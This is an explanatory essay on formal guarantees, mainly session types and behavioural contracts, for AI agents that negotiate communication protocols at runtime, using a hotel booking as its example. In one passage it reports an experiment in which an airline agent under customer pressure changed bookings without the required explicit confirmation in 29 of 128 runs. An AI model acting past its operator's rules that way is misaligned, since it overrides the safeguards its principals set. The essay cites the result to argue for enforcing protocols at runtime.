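# Can behavioral guarantees survive when AI agents negotiate their own interfaces at runtime?

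## How agents come to agree on an interface while running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to say and which tools to call on behalf of a person or an organization. When an agent works with another agent or with ordinary software, the two sides need an interface, which is an agreement on the format, allowed order and meaning of their messages. A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields and data types of one message. A protocol is the set of rules for who may send which message, and when, during an exchange. Meaning is harder to write down than either. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a field named "temperature". A schema can require a number there, but both programs also have to know that the number stands for degrees Celsius in central London.

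A hotel booking needs all of this. A traveler's agent sends a hotel's agent a request with the dates, the number of guests and the kind of room. The hotel's agent replies with a quote, which gives a price and an expiry time. The traveler's agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it then sends the payment, and the hotel's agent returns a booking reference. Even this short exchange can go wrong in several places. The hotel's program may give the price per night while the traveler's program reads it as the total for the stay. Or the traveler's program may accept and then wait for an invoice that never comes, because the hotel's program is waiting for the money. Programmers call this a deadlock, in which the parties wait for one another and none can continue.

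Organizations have mostly had their engineers settle interfaces in advance, which takes a lot of work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services had to write custom code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks, and to start from scratch with every new vendor. Forty travel companies and 500 hotels would make 20,000 such pairs. A common standard reduces that to 540 implementations, one for each company, but somebody still has to maintain them. Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard that the foundation took over in August 2026, shows why maintenance is needed. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the guides of 2025, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. The address at which an agent publishes its description has a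 new name, and the description now contains a list in place of a single web address. An old client that contacts an agent supporting only version 1.0 gets an error. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) label the move to the new version a breaking change.

### Four ways to settle an interface

Agents can avoid some of this work by leaving part of the interface open until they meet. There are four cases to distinguish, depending on how much the agents leave open.

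With a fixed interface, agents have nothing to negotiate while running. A hotel, for example, publishes one booking interface, programmers write code for it, and both sides can check their code before any traveler uses it. Marro and colleagues cite Britain's open banking standard, which any developer can implement but covers only a narrow range of banking data.

With a published list, people write several interfaces in advance and the agents pick one at runtime. The two best-known agent standards work this way. One is the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, which connects agents to tools and data. An MCP server answers a standard query with a list of its tools and an input schema for each. A weather tool, for instance, takes a "location", which must be a string containing a city name or zip code. An agent can choose among the listed tools, but it cannot negotiate different fields.

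The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) calls it the largest revision since launch. The maintainers added a formal deprecation policy so that later changes would not break existing software. They also replaced MCP's two-way connection, which kept state between messages, with plain requests and responses. For the hotel, MCP can fix the form of calls to a quoting tool and a payment tool, but the two input schemas don't specify which tool an agent should call first.

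Agents use A2A to delegate work to other agents. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and MuleSoft's connector still targeted it in November. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and lists the connections and versions it supports, in order of preference. The client takes the first entry it can use and names the version in a header. Ghumare calls this "a published list plus a header, not content negotiation".

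A2A does have rules about order. Each task moves through named states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and a message sent to a finished task produces an error. But these states are the same for every kind of work, so none of them means that the traveler has accepted the quote. A message can hold text, raw data, a link or structured data, and each agent's tools, memory and plans stay hidden from the other. Two agents can therefore follow A2A fully and still need another way to agree on what a quote contains and whether payment comes before the booking reference.

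Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into such gaps when they put three of their agents behind A2A to avoid writing a separate contract for each. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about an answer's origin for a second person to check it, though they would still choose it again. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 agent protocols and found increasingly mature support for transport and schemas but little for clarifying what a message means. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield", which passes any format check but doesn't specify which Springfield.

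The third case is the negotiated document, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the interface. The agents discuss in ordinary language how they will exchange data and write down what they agree on as a protocol document. Each agent then turns that document into code for its own side.

Lastly, agents can use free natural language throughout. A model interprets each message afresh, and the agents never settle on a fixed interface. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) is a standard for such exchanges.

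*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, June 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols by several criteria, including how flexible their schemas are. Two have a single schema. Five, including MCP and A2A, offer several schemas defined in advance. Two, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate schemas at runtime. The sample dates from July 2025, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which it includes, merged into A2A a month later, so the proportions are weak evidence about the market. The taxonomy also has no class for free language. It counts an agent that accepts one text field as having a schema, and a very stable one. This definition is reasonable, but it means a schema can guarantee very little, since "any text" is a valid description of every message in the hotel example, including the wrong ones.

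### Agora

Marro and colleagues presented the Agora protocol in 2024. Their simplest demonstration involves two agents, one that manages bookings for guided tours in London and one that runs a weather service. The tour agent begins by asking in plain English for the forecast for a certain day. The weather agent's model reads the question, queries a database and replies in a sentence that the day will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 millimeters of precipitation. Both agents pay for a model call each time.

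After several such exchanges, the tour agent looks for a suitable protocol that the weather agent already supports. (An Agora agent can publish a list of these, so a system that negotiates can still use published lists.) It finds none, so it opens a negotiation. It proposes that the question contain a date and a location and that the answer contain a temperature, a precipitation figure and a weather condition, all in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The weather agent returns a fuller version that specifies the date format, the units and four permitted conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy. The tour agent agrees.

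The result is a plain-text protocol document. Agora identifies each document by its hash, a short string computed from the text, so in practice different texts get different names and no central authority has to assign them. From then on, the tour agent's messages have three fields: the hash, a list of places to download the document, and the body of the query. A receiver that does not have the document downloads it, recomputes the hash, and keeps the text if the hashes match. A receiver that cannot use the protocol sends back a standard rejection.

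Each agent then independently writes a routine, a piece of ordinary code, for its own side, without showing the code to the other. The routines handle later queries without a model call. If a routine fails or a query is a one-off, the agents go back to natural language. They can also pass the document on, so that agents that have never met can use a protocol that others negotiated.

A matching hash establishes that both agents hold the same text, but not that they understand it the same way. The weather document, for example, does not cover places the service does not know or dates too far ahead to forecast, so two programmers could handle those queries differently. The sender also cannot tell from the hash what will process its message, because Agora allows one agent to run a routine while the other hands every query to its model. A proof about the routine would no longer apply whenever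 the routine fails and the model takes over in natural language.

Marro and colleagues designed Agora to save money, and their figures concern money. Negotiating the weather protocol and writing both routines cost 0.043 US dollars in model calls, against an average of 0.020 dollars for one exchange in natural language. If the finished code costs next to nothing to run, the agreement pays for itself once the number of exchanges exceeds

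$$\frac{0.043}{0.020} = 2.15,$$

that is, from the third exchange on.

They also built a network of 100 agents, 85 acting for users and 15 offering services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. A user's agent looked for an existing document after three exchanges with the same service on the same kind of task, and opened a negotiation after five. A thousand queries cost $7.67, against $36.23 for a network that used only natural language. Checking whether an existing document would do took 22 percent of the smaller sum, more than three times the 6 percent spent on negotiation. Writing code took 17 percent. These are 2024 prices for the models used (GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and are now of historical interest.

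The experiment did not measure correctness, so it does not show whether the cheaper network made more or fewer mistakes than the expensive one. The only failures Marro and colleagues count are 8 of the 1,000 queries, which were lost when Google's servers did not respond. Every task was a single request and reply, so there was almost no chance of getting the order of messages wrong. Some of the services were also mock-ups. The taxi tool, for example, did not assign a taxi. Agora's demonstrations do not include the harder case of the hotel booking, where a quote expires and money changes hands. In the paper's sketch of a trip to Paris, the agents gather flights, cars and rooms, and the user then decides whether to book.

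A later benchmark, *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026), measured more than cost. It ran the same tasks over A2A, IBM's protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora. In one test, the researchers killed three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin. Afterwards, the agents on A2A found answers at 98.85 percent of their earlier rate, and those on Agora at 81.29 percent. In another test, with a queue of a thousand entries, Agora averaged 13.14 seconds per request and IBM's protocol 9.66. But the researchers wrote each workflow once and changed only the communication underneath. That is the right way to compare how well protocols carry traffic, but it doesn't test whether agents can negotiate a new interface and then keep to it.

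### The Agent Network Protocol

The other negotiating protocol in the taxonomy, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), comes from an open-source community. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from the same problems as Marro and colleagues: engineers take a long time to design and update protocols, and natural language is imprecise and takes a lot of computation to process. Agents using ANP first verify each other's identity, then negotiate in a fixed sequence of steps.

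In the hotel example, the traveler's agent would send a request in natural language with its needs, its inputs, the outputs it expects, and one or more candidate protocols. The hotel's agent compares this with its own capabilities, then accepts, refuses, or proposes a protocol of its own. They continue until they agree or give up. Each side then generates and deploys code for the protocol. Before going live, the agents agree on test data and run their new programs against each other, correcting them where necessary. Agora lacks this testing step. If the hotel later starts asking for a deposit, the agents repeat the process.

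Joint testing is an improvement because it can expose a mismatch before any money moves, but like all testing, it checks only the runs that are tried. Suppose the agents try a booking that ends in acceptance and another that ends in refusal, and both work. They may still have missed the run in which the quote expires while the acceptance is on its way. In that run, the hotel's program has released the room and closed the exchange, while the traveler's program goes on waiting for payment details. If the document lets the traveler ask for a fresh quote after refusing one, there is no longest possible run, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. A behavioral guarantee is a property that holds for every possible run of an exchange, including those nobody has tried.

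Chang and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation is slow and that doing it for every communication would take enormous resources. As in Agora, their agents save what they have negotiated and share it with others for reuse. They leave how to reward agents for sharing and how to select a consensus protocol to further research. They also require high-risk operations, such as money transfers, to carry a signature that the agent can make only after its user explicitly confirms. The traveler would therefore approve the payment even if the agents had arranged everything else. This protects against an unauthorized payment but doesn't ensure that a booking reference follows an authorized one.

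### How much of this is in use

Evidence of adoption is plentiful for MCP, mixed for A2A, and close to absent for runtime negotiation. Anthropic, which created MCP, reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Download counts tend to overstate use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but a number that large does suggest that MCP is widely used.

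The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and has an interest in its success, points to more than 150 supporting organizations and to production systems. One is Huawei's phone assistant, which uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps. Outsiders report less use. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted 5 users among 22 AI firms in November. Dougherty (2026), a developer who recommends the protocol, writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage remains low although many frameworks support it, and that advanced multi-agent systems still mostly run on a single machine. These accounts are compatible, since an organization can back a standard without sending much traffic over it.

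Sander and colleagues describe Agora, one of the two protocols that negotiate, as not production ready. The white paper for the other, ANP, describes a design but reports no deployment. So far, agents with no prior connection have written their own interfaces mainly in demonstrations. Most agents that work with other companies' software today use an interface that people wrote.

### The question

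People also have time to check such an interface. A developer can look for runs of the hotel's protocol that end in deadlock and correct them before release, and can do the same for each entry on a published list. Agents write a negotiated document minutes or seconds before first using it, and possibly no person ever reads it. Each agent can inspect its own code but not the other's, and the other side may benefit from a misunderstanding. When agents use free language, there is no document to examine.

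The traveler and the hotel want several guarantees. Every message should have a form that its receiver can process. Messages should come only in the agreed order, so that no payment precedes an accepted quote. Neither program should wait for a message that the other will not send, and every exchange should end. A payment should always bring a booking reference, and "price" should mean the same amount to both. Some of these properties concern only the form and order of messages, which a machine can check against a precise description. Others depend on what the words refer to, or on what the hotel does after the money arrives.

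The question is which of these properties someone can still guarantee for every possible run when the agents have agreed on the interface themselves. It matters whether the guarantee comes from the people who built the agents, the agents themselves, or a third party between them. It also matters whether that party can give it before the agents meet, between their agreement and the first live message, or only while they are exchanging messages.

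## What session types guarantee, and what they assume

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have been working out how to guarantee several of these properties for interfaces that people settle in advance. They treat one complete exchange, such as a hotel booking, as a session. A session type formally describes one party's side of a session, and a checker can compare a program with it before the program runs. Compilers already use types to check single values, for example by rejecting code that multiplies a price by a name. But the survey *Behavioral Types in Programming Languages* (Ancona, Bono et al., 2016) explains that most languages treat a network connection as a pipe for raw bytes or text. The compiler then cannot check which messages are exchanged, or in what order.

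*Types for Dyadic Interaction* (Honda, 1993) gave types to the basic moves of a two-party conversation: sending, receiving, doing one thing after another, offering a choice and making one. *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming* (Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo, 1998) added loops and used a cash machine as an example. The user sends a code, then picks deposit, withdrawal, balance or quit, and can repeat this as often as she likes. The machine answers a withdrawal request with either "dispense" and an amount, or "overdraft". A user program that doesn't handle "overdraft" fails the type check.

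### The traveler and the hotel

Six constructions are enough to write most two-party session types.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $!U.S$ | send a value of data type $U$, then continue as $S$ |
| $?U.S$ | receive a value of data type $U$, then continue as $S$ |
| $\oplus\{l_1:S_1,\dots,l_n:S_n\}$ | choose one of the labels, send it, and continue with the matching $S_i$ |
| $\&\{l_1:S_1,\dots,l_n:S_n\}$ | let the other party choose a label, and continue with the matching $S_i$ |
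| $\mu t.S$ | a loop: wherever $t$ appears inside $S$, start $S$ again |
| $\text{end}$ | the session is over |

The traveler's side of the hotel booking looks like this:

$$T_{\mathsf t} = {!}\text{Request}.\,{?}\text{Quote}.\oplus\{\text{accept}: {!}\text{Payment}.\,{?}\text{Reference}.\text{end},\;\; \text{refuse}: \text{end}\}$$

The traveler's program sends a request, receives a quote, and then chooses "accept" or "refuse". After "accept" it sends the payment and receives a booking reference, and after "refuse" it does nothing more.

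Nobody has to write the hotel's side separately. Each send becomes a receive, each choice becomes an offer, and the reverse:

$$T_{\mathsf h} = \overline{T_{\mathsf t}} = {?}\text{Request}.\,{!}\text{Quote}.\,\&\{\text{accept}: {?}\text{Payment}.\,{!}\text{Reference}.\text{end},\;\; \text{refuse}: \text{end}\}$$

This operation is called duality, and applying it twice gives back the original type. Two programs whose types are dual are compatible at every step.

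The checker works through a program one instruction at a time. In simplified form, the 1998 rule for sending is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : U \qquad \Gamma \vdash P \,\triangleright\, k : S}{\Gamma \vdash k![e];P \,\triangleright\, k : {!}U.S}$$

Here $\Gamma$ records the types of the names and variables that the program uses, and $k$ is the channel. A program that sends $e$ on $k$ and then continues as $P$ has the type $!U.S$ if $e$ is a value of type $U$ and $P$ has the type $S$. Each kind of instruction has a similar rule. If the type offers a choice, the program needs code for every label. Both branches of an if-statement have to follow the type.

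In the earlier example, the traveler's program accepted a quote and then waited for an invoice while the hotel waited for payment. A checker that compares this program with $T_{\mathsf t}$ rejects the instruction to receive an invoice, because the type requires a send at that point.

Loops are where the method most clearly improves on testing. Suppose the traveler may ask for another quote:

$$\mu t.\,{!}\text{Request}.\,{?}\text{Quote}.\oplus\{\text{accept}: {!}\text{Payment}.\,{?}\text{Reference}.\text{end},\;\; \text{again}: t,\;\; \text{refuse}: \text{end}\}$$

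The checker examines the body of this loop only once, assuming that the program has the right type whenever it returns to the start. The result holds for any number of rounds, which no finite set of tests can establish.

The check also exposes the case where a quote expires while the acceptance is in transit. These types don't represent time, and exactly one party decides at each choice. A hotel program that ends the exchange on its own when a quote expires therefore fails the check, because its type requires it to keep waiting for "accept" or "refuse". A designer who wants quotes to expire must have the hotel reply to the acceptance with either "confirmed" or "expired", and the traveler's program then needs code for both.

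### Adding a payment service

Most hotels use a separate payment service to handle cards. When that service joins the exchange, duality is no longer enough, because the traveler's type does not describe the messages between the payment service and the hotel.

Suppose the booking is split into three separate two-party sessions. The traveler's program accepts the quote, waits for the booking reference, and only then pays. The hotel's program waits for notice of payment before it issues a reference, and the payment service waits for the traveler's money. All three programs wait forever, even though the two types in each session are dual, because the separate types don't specify the order between messages that belong to different pairs. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, point out this loss of ordering with an example of two buyers who pool their money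 for an expensive book.

Their solution is the global type, which describes the whole conversation from outside. Leaving out the data types and writing $\mathsf t$, $\mathsf h$ and $\mathsf p$ for the traveler, the hotel and the payment service, a first attempt at the booking is

$$G = \mathsf t \to \mathsf h:\text{request}.\;\; \mathsf h \to \mathsf t:\text{quote}.\;\; \mathsf t \to \mathsf h:\begin{cases}\text{accept}.\;\; \mathsf t \to \mathsf p:\text{pay}.\;\; \mathsf p \to \mathsf h:\text{paid}.\;\; \mathsf h \to \mathsf t:\text{reference}.\;\;\text{end}\\ \text{refuse}.\;\;\text{end}\end{cases}$$

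Projection derives each party's own type from $G$. For a party $c$, and a message from $a$ to $b$ with possible labels $m_i$, the rule is

$$(a \to b:\{m_i.G_i\})\restriction c = \begin{cases} b \oplus \{m_i.(G_i \restriction c)\} & \text{if } c = a\\ a \,\&\, \{m_i.(G_i \restriction c)\} & \text{if } c = b\\ \text{the merge of all } G_i \restriction c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Projection gives the sender a choice and the receiver an offer. No other party sees the message, so each one's behavior in the different branches has to merge into a single type. If it can't, projection fails and the designer has to change $G$.

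Projection fails for this booking because nobody tells the payment service whether the traveler accepted or refused. After an acceptance, the service has to receive "pay" and send "paid". After a refusal, it has to stop. If its program waits for a payment, it will wait forever when the traveler refuses, and if it stops, it will miss the payment when the traveler accepts.

This mistake is easy to leave in an informal agreement. Someone describing the booking in English could write "if the traveler refuses, the exchange ends", which is true for the traveler and the hotel, the two parties the writer has in mind. Testing the refusal might not reveal the problem either, because both of their programs finish normally.

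To repair the protocol, the traveler also has to inform the payment service:

$$\text{refuse}.\;\; \mathsf t \to \mathsf p:\text{cancel}.\;\;\text{end}$$

The payment service's type is then

$$G \restriction \mathsf p = \mathsf t \,\&\, \{\text{pay}.\;\mathsf h \oplus \{\text{paid}.\,\text{end}\},\;\; \text{cancel}.\,\text{end}\}$$

The extra message has no commercial content and serves only to tell the payment service which branch the others have taken. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, give a bare example of why such messages are necessary. One agent tosses a coin until it gets tails, and a second agent has to perform one step per toss. The second agent can't know how many steps to take unless the first sends it a signal each time. (Their software adds these signals automatically.)

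The projection rule of 2008 requires an uninvolved party to behave identically in every branch. It still rejects the repaired protocol, although nothing can go wrong in it, because "pay" and "cancel" are different messages. *Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2024) calls this rule plain merging. A later rule, full merging, lets an uninvolved party receive different messages in different branches if they come from the same sender. Full merging accepts the repaired protocol but not the first attempt, in which the payment service receives no message after a refusal.

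Under the older rule, a designer could have the traveler send an amount in both branches, with zero meaning refusal, and have the payment service notify the hotel in both. That protocol projects, but it encodes the refusal as a number, which the checker does not interpret, instead of a label, which the checker compares.

### What the theorems state

Let $P$ now stand for all the programs in a session together, and write $P \to P'$ for one step of their execution. $\Gamma \vdash P \triangleright \Delta$ means that the checker accepts $P$, where $\Delta$ records what each party still has to do. The main results depend on a theorem called subject reduction, by which programs that pass the check at the start still pass it after every step:

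$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash P \triangleright \Delta \text{ and } P \to P', \text{ then } \Gamma \vdash P' \triangleright \Delta' \text{ with } \Delta' = \Delta \text{ or } \Delta \to \Delta'$$

The guarantee holds when $\Delta$ comes from a coherent global type, in which every party has a projection and no two messages can collide on one channel. In the two-buyer example, the second buyer receives a quote from the seller and an offer to contribute from the first buyer. Either may arrive first, so a program that took both from a single queue could mistake one for the other. The checker detects this collision before the program runs.

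Communication safety follows under the same condition. If a program is ready to receive any of the labels $\{l_i\}_{i \in I}$ and the next message in its queue is $l_j$, then $j \in I$, so the receiver always has code for the message that arrives. This is the first guarantee that the traveler and the hotel wanted.

Session fidelity concerns order. Whenever the programs communicate, the global type permits that step:

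$$\text{if } P \text{ follows } G \text{ and } P \to P' \text{ by a communication, then } G \to G' \text{ and } P' \text{ follows } G'$$

No payment can therefore precede an accepted quote, because no sequence of steps in $G$ has them in that order.

Progress means that the programs never get stuck before they have finished:

$$\text{if } P \to^{*} P', \text{ then } P' \equiv \mathbf 0 \text{ or } P' \to P'' \text{ for some } P''$$

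Here $\to^{*}$ stands for any number of steps and $\mathbf 0$ for a finished program. Honda and colleagues prove this theorem in 2008 for programs that have a coherent global type and are also "simple" and "well-linked". Simple programs don't interleave sessions, so none of them waits in one session for something that depends on another. Well-linked programs always find partners when they open a session. The three-way deadlock above breaks the first condition, as does the cash machine from the 1998 paper, which contacts the bank while it is still serving its user. The 1998 paper's theorem does cover that machine, but it rules out mismatched messages, not deadlock.

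This restriction matters for agents because an agent that books a trip may well deal with an airline and a hotel at once. The theorem still applies if the agent runs the two bookings as independent programs. But if it waits for the airline to confirm a seat before answering the hotel, the designer has to put the airline and the hotel in the same global type or prove some other way that the combination cannot get stuck.

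Progress does not guarantee that the exchange ends. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) proves deadlock freedom in a recent form of the theory, meaning that either every party returns a result or some communication will happen. This holds even if a traveler keeps asking for another quote forever. Pérez's lecture slides, *Type-based Communication Correctness in Multi-agent Systems* (2018), list termination as a separate property. In a protocol without loops, each message uses up part of a finite type, so the exchange ends as long as no program's own calculations run forever.

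Hou and colleagues report that, about ten years after the first multiparty theory, two researchers found errors in several published proofs of these guarantees for systems with full merging. The proofs relied on a property that holds under plain merging but not full merging. Some later papers concluded that the approach itself was unsound. Hou and colleagues respond that the theorem and the projection algorithm were correct and only the proofs were wrong. They give a new proof for synchronous communication, in which sender and receiver act together.

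*Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types: A Mechanised Proof of Subject Reduction* (Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone, 2025) reports a more serious fault in the 2008 theory, a counterexample to its subject reduction theorem. One party tells a second which branch to take and then, in that branch, sends a value to a third. The third party can read the value before the second has read the branch choice from its queue, although the global type requires the choice to be read first. Tirore and colleagues added a restriction that excludes such cases and checked the repaired proof by computer. The counterexample requires several parties to share the same queues, so it cannot arise in most later theories, which give each ordered pair of parties its own queue. The guarantees therefore stand, but a designer has to know which version of the theory a tool implements.

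### Replacing one party with another

Hotels update their software, and it would be wasteful to recheck every traveler's program each time. Subtyping determines when a program with one type can safely take the place of a program with another. The replacement may accept more than the original and may send less. In symbols, where $S \le S'$ means that a program of type $S$ can stand in for one of type $S'$, and $I \subseteq J$:

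$$\oplus\{l_i:S_i\}_{i\in I} \le \oplus\{l_j:S'_j\}_{j\in J} \qquad\qquad \&\{l_j:S_j\}_{j\in J} \le \&\{l_i:S'_i\}_{i\in I}$$

provided that $S_i \le S'_i$ for every label the two have in common. (Some authors, including Pérez, write the order the other way around, because they compare channels instead of programs.)

A hotel can thus start accepting a third answer to its quote, "hold for a day", without affecting travelers who only accept or refuse, but it can't start answering an acceptance with "waitlisted", because existing travelers have no code to handle that reply. The same holds for data. In Pérez's example, a server adds or compares real numbers, and clients that send only whole numbers or never ask for a comparison can use it safely. By this test, A2A's change from a single web address to a list was bound to break old clients, since a program written to read one address can't read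 a list.

The traveler's program may also send less, so a program that accepts every quote is a legitimate replacement for one that chooses.

When messages wait in queues, a party can sometimes also change the order of its own actions. *Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely* (Pischke, Masters and Yoshida, 2025) uses a form of subtyping that allows this, so that programs can save time. But a reordering that is harmless for communication may be bad for the user. If the traveler's program sends its acceptance before it has read the quote, both messages still arrive and both programs still finish, but the traveler has agreed to an unknown price. Hou and colleagues also note that no algorithm can decide in general whether one type is an asynchronous subtype of another.

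### What the proofs take for granted

A single company can usually satisfy the conditions of these theorems inside its own systems, but several of them are harder to satisfy when agents have only just encountered each other.

Session types require all parties to start from the same complete protocol, written in formal notation before the session opens. In the 2008 theory, a program that joins a session must match its projection of one shared global type. The proof doesn't depend on how long before the session that type was written, so negotiation at runtime is not in itself an obstacle. An Agora protocol document exists before the session opens, but it is in English, which a projection algorithm can't process.

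The protocol must also include every outcome that the parties may need to report. In the booking above, the only message the payment service can send after "pay" is "paid". If the bank declines the card, a service that follows its type has no truthful message to send. The designer should have added "declined", along with whatever the hotel and the traveler do next, because the parties cannot add a label halfway through a session.

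Session types assume that every choice has a finite list of distinct labels and that the receiver recognizes each one without error. Software that checks for an exact string such as "accept" can meet this condition. A program that has to classify "Fine, if breakfast is included" as acceptance or refusal is not guaranteed to. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, built an airline agent that looks for a word such as "yes" before it changes a booking, and warns that the test would also pass "yes, but not that one". A misread label is worse than a single wrong message because it puts the parties in different branches of the protocol. The hotel then waits for a payment while the traveler waits for an answer about breakfast, even though each program is following its own type correctly.

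The theorems also assume a reliable network. In the 2008 model, messages from one sender on one channel arrive in order, and no rule allows a message to be lost or a program to crash. The model therefore doesn't cover the queries that Agora's test network lost to unresponsive servers.

Another condition is that every endpoint passes the check. A traveler who checks only their own program learns that it will send nothing out of turn and has code for every message the type allows. This is useful, but it doesn't prevent deadlock, because an unchecked hotel can take the money and send nothing. The traveler usually can't check the hotel's program, because strangers don't normally show each other their code. Ancona and colleagues describe an alternative, in which a monitor generated from the global type watches the unchecked parties.

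Even when every party passes, data types cover only the form of the data. If the quote is a number, 180 is valid whether the hotel means 180 dollars per night or for the whole stay. "Paid" is a valid message even if no money has moved, and any string is a valid booking reference. Session types can therefore meet only part of the traveler's requirement that a payment always bring a booking reference. They can ensure that a string follows the payment, but not that the hotel has reserved a room. Some extensions also compare values and could require the amount paid to equal the amount quoted, but they still could not establish that the hotel intends to honor the booking.

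### Why a language model cannot pass the check

A type checker works by examining a program's instructions. A language model also runs on instructions, but they are the same whatever text it produces. They combine the input with billions of stored numbers and select the next piece of text from the resulting probabilities. None of them corresponds to "send accept" or "wait for the quote", so the rules have nothing to apply to. The only type a checker can derive for the whole computation is a function from text to text. Sikaroudi concludes that developers have to enforce a model's side of a protocol at runtime.

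A written instruction to the model does not replace the check, because a behavioral guarantee would have to hold even when customers are uncooperative. In Sikaroudi's experiment, the airline's policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. An ordinary agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 always complied when the simulated customers were cooperative. When customers replied "just do it and stop asking" to the first request for confirmation, the agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs.

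However, a model can make decisions inside a program that does pass the type check. The rule for an if-statement requires only that the condition be true or false and that both branches follow the type, no matter how the program computes the condition. In a traveler's program, for example, the model can read the quote and answer yes or no, and ordinary code can then send "accept" or "refuse". Bollig and colleagues build their system on this separation. They treat each model call as a function with a typed result and unknown contents, so they can prove that the agents' coordination is free of deadlock but not that the model's answers are right.

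This works only if the call returns and the surrounding code converts the result into one of the permitted values. If the model's reply doesn't match any of them, the code can ask again a limited number of times and then send "refuse". The model may still accept a room for the wrong week, but the acceptance will come at a point where the protocol allows one and in a form the hotel's program can process.

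## Checking whether two strangers' contracts fit together

When two agents meet for the first time, nobody has written a global type from which each could derive its part. Each has its own idea of how a booking works. If both have written theirs down as a behavioral contract, a formal statement of what a party will do and what it expects, software can compare the two contracts before the first message.

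Castagna, Gesbert and Padovani, in *A Theory of Contracts for Web Services* (2009), worked out this comparison for web services, programs that other programs call over the internet. Companies could already list their services in searchable registries, but the standard descriptions covered little more than single requests and replies, much like an MCP tool list today. A contract also specifies the order of messages. In the previous section's notation, with $!$ for sending and $?$ for receiving, contracts are built from four constructions.

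| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $0$ | do nothing more |
| $\alpha.\sigma$ | send or receive the message $\alpha$, then continue as $\sigma$ |
| $\sigma \oplus \tau$ | decide alone whether to continue as $\sigma$ or as $\tau$ |
| $\sigma + \tau$ | let the other party decide |

Contracts can also contain loops. The client, the party that starts the exchange, has one more symbol, $e$, which marks a point where it can stop successfully.

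### Finding the stuck state

Suppose a traveler's agent wants to see a booking reference before it pays, and a hotel's agent wants the money before it issues one. Their contracts are

$$\rho = {!}\text{request}.\,{?}\text{quote}.\,({!}\text{accept}.\,{?}\text{reference}.\,{!}\text{pay}.\,e \;\oplus\; {!}\text{refuse}.\,e)$$

$$\sigma = {?}\text{request}.\,{!}\text{quote}.\,({?}\text{accept}.\,{?}\text{pay}.\,{!}\text{reference}.\,0 \;+\; {?}\text{refuse}.\,0)$$

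Both contracts are reasonable descriptions of a booking, and they contain the same six messages. To compare them, a program follows them together and records each combination of positions they can reach. Each party has six positions, so there are 36 combinations, but only five are reachable.

| State | The traveler can | The hotel can | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send "request" | receive "request" | 2 |
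| 2 | receive "quote" | send "quote" | 3 |
| 3 | send "accept" or "refuse" | receive "accept" or "refuse" | 4 after "accept", 5 after "refuse" |
| 4 | receive "reference" | receive "pay" | none |
| 5 | stop | stop | none |

State 4 has no next state although neither party has finished, so the contracts don't fit together. The agents learn this before the traveler sends a request. They also learn where they disagree, so they know what to renegotiate. If the traveler's agent agrees to pay first, it changes the order of two messages in its contract and the agents run the comparison again.

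Compliance is the relation between two contracts whose holders can always finish their exchange. The exact definition uses ready sets. A ready set contains the actions that a party offers at a given moment, after it has made any decisions of its own. The contract $a \oplus b$ has two ready sets, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, because the party picks one and offers only that. The contract $a + b$ has the single ready set $\{a, b\}$. Let $\text{co}(r)$ be the set $r$ with every send turned into a receive and the reverse. A client contract $\rho$ complies with a service contract $\sigma$ if two conditions hold:

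$$\text{for every ready set } r \text{ of } \rho \text{ and } s \text{ of } \sigma:\quad e \in r \;\text{ or }\; \text{co}(r) \cap s \neq \emptyset$$

$$\text{if } \rho \text{ and } \sigma \text{ exchange a message and become } \rho' \text{ and } \sigma', \text{ then } \rho' \text{ complies with } \sigma'$$

In state 4 the traveler's only ready set is $\{?\text{reference}\}$ and the hotel's is $\{?\text{pay}\}$. Reversing the direction of the action in the traveler's set gives $\{!\text{reference}\}$, which shares no action with the hotel's set, and the traveler can't stop in this state.

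The word "every" in the first condition matters when both parties can make decisions. Suppose the hotel may withdraw its quote while it waits for an answer:

$$({?}\text{accept}.\,\dots + {?}\text{refuse}.\,0) \;\oplus\; {!}\text{expired}.\,0$$

A traveler that has decided to accept will offer only $\{!\text{accept}\}$, while a hotel that has decided to withdraw will offer only $\{!\text{expired}\}$. These don't match, so the comparison fails, even though most test runs would succeed.

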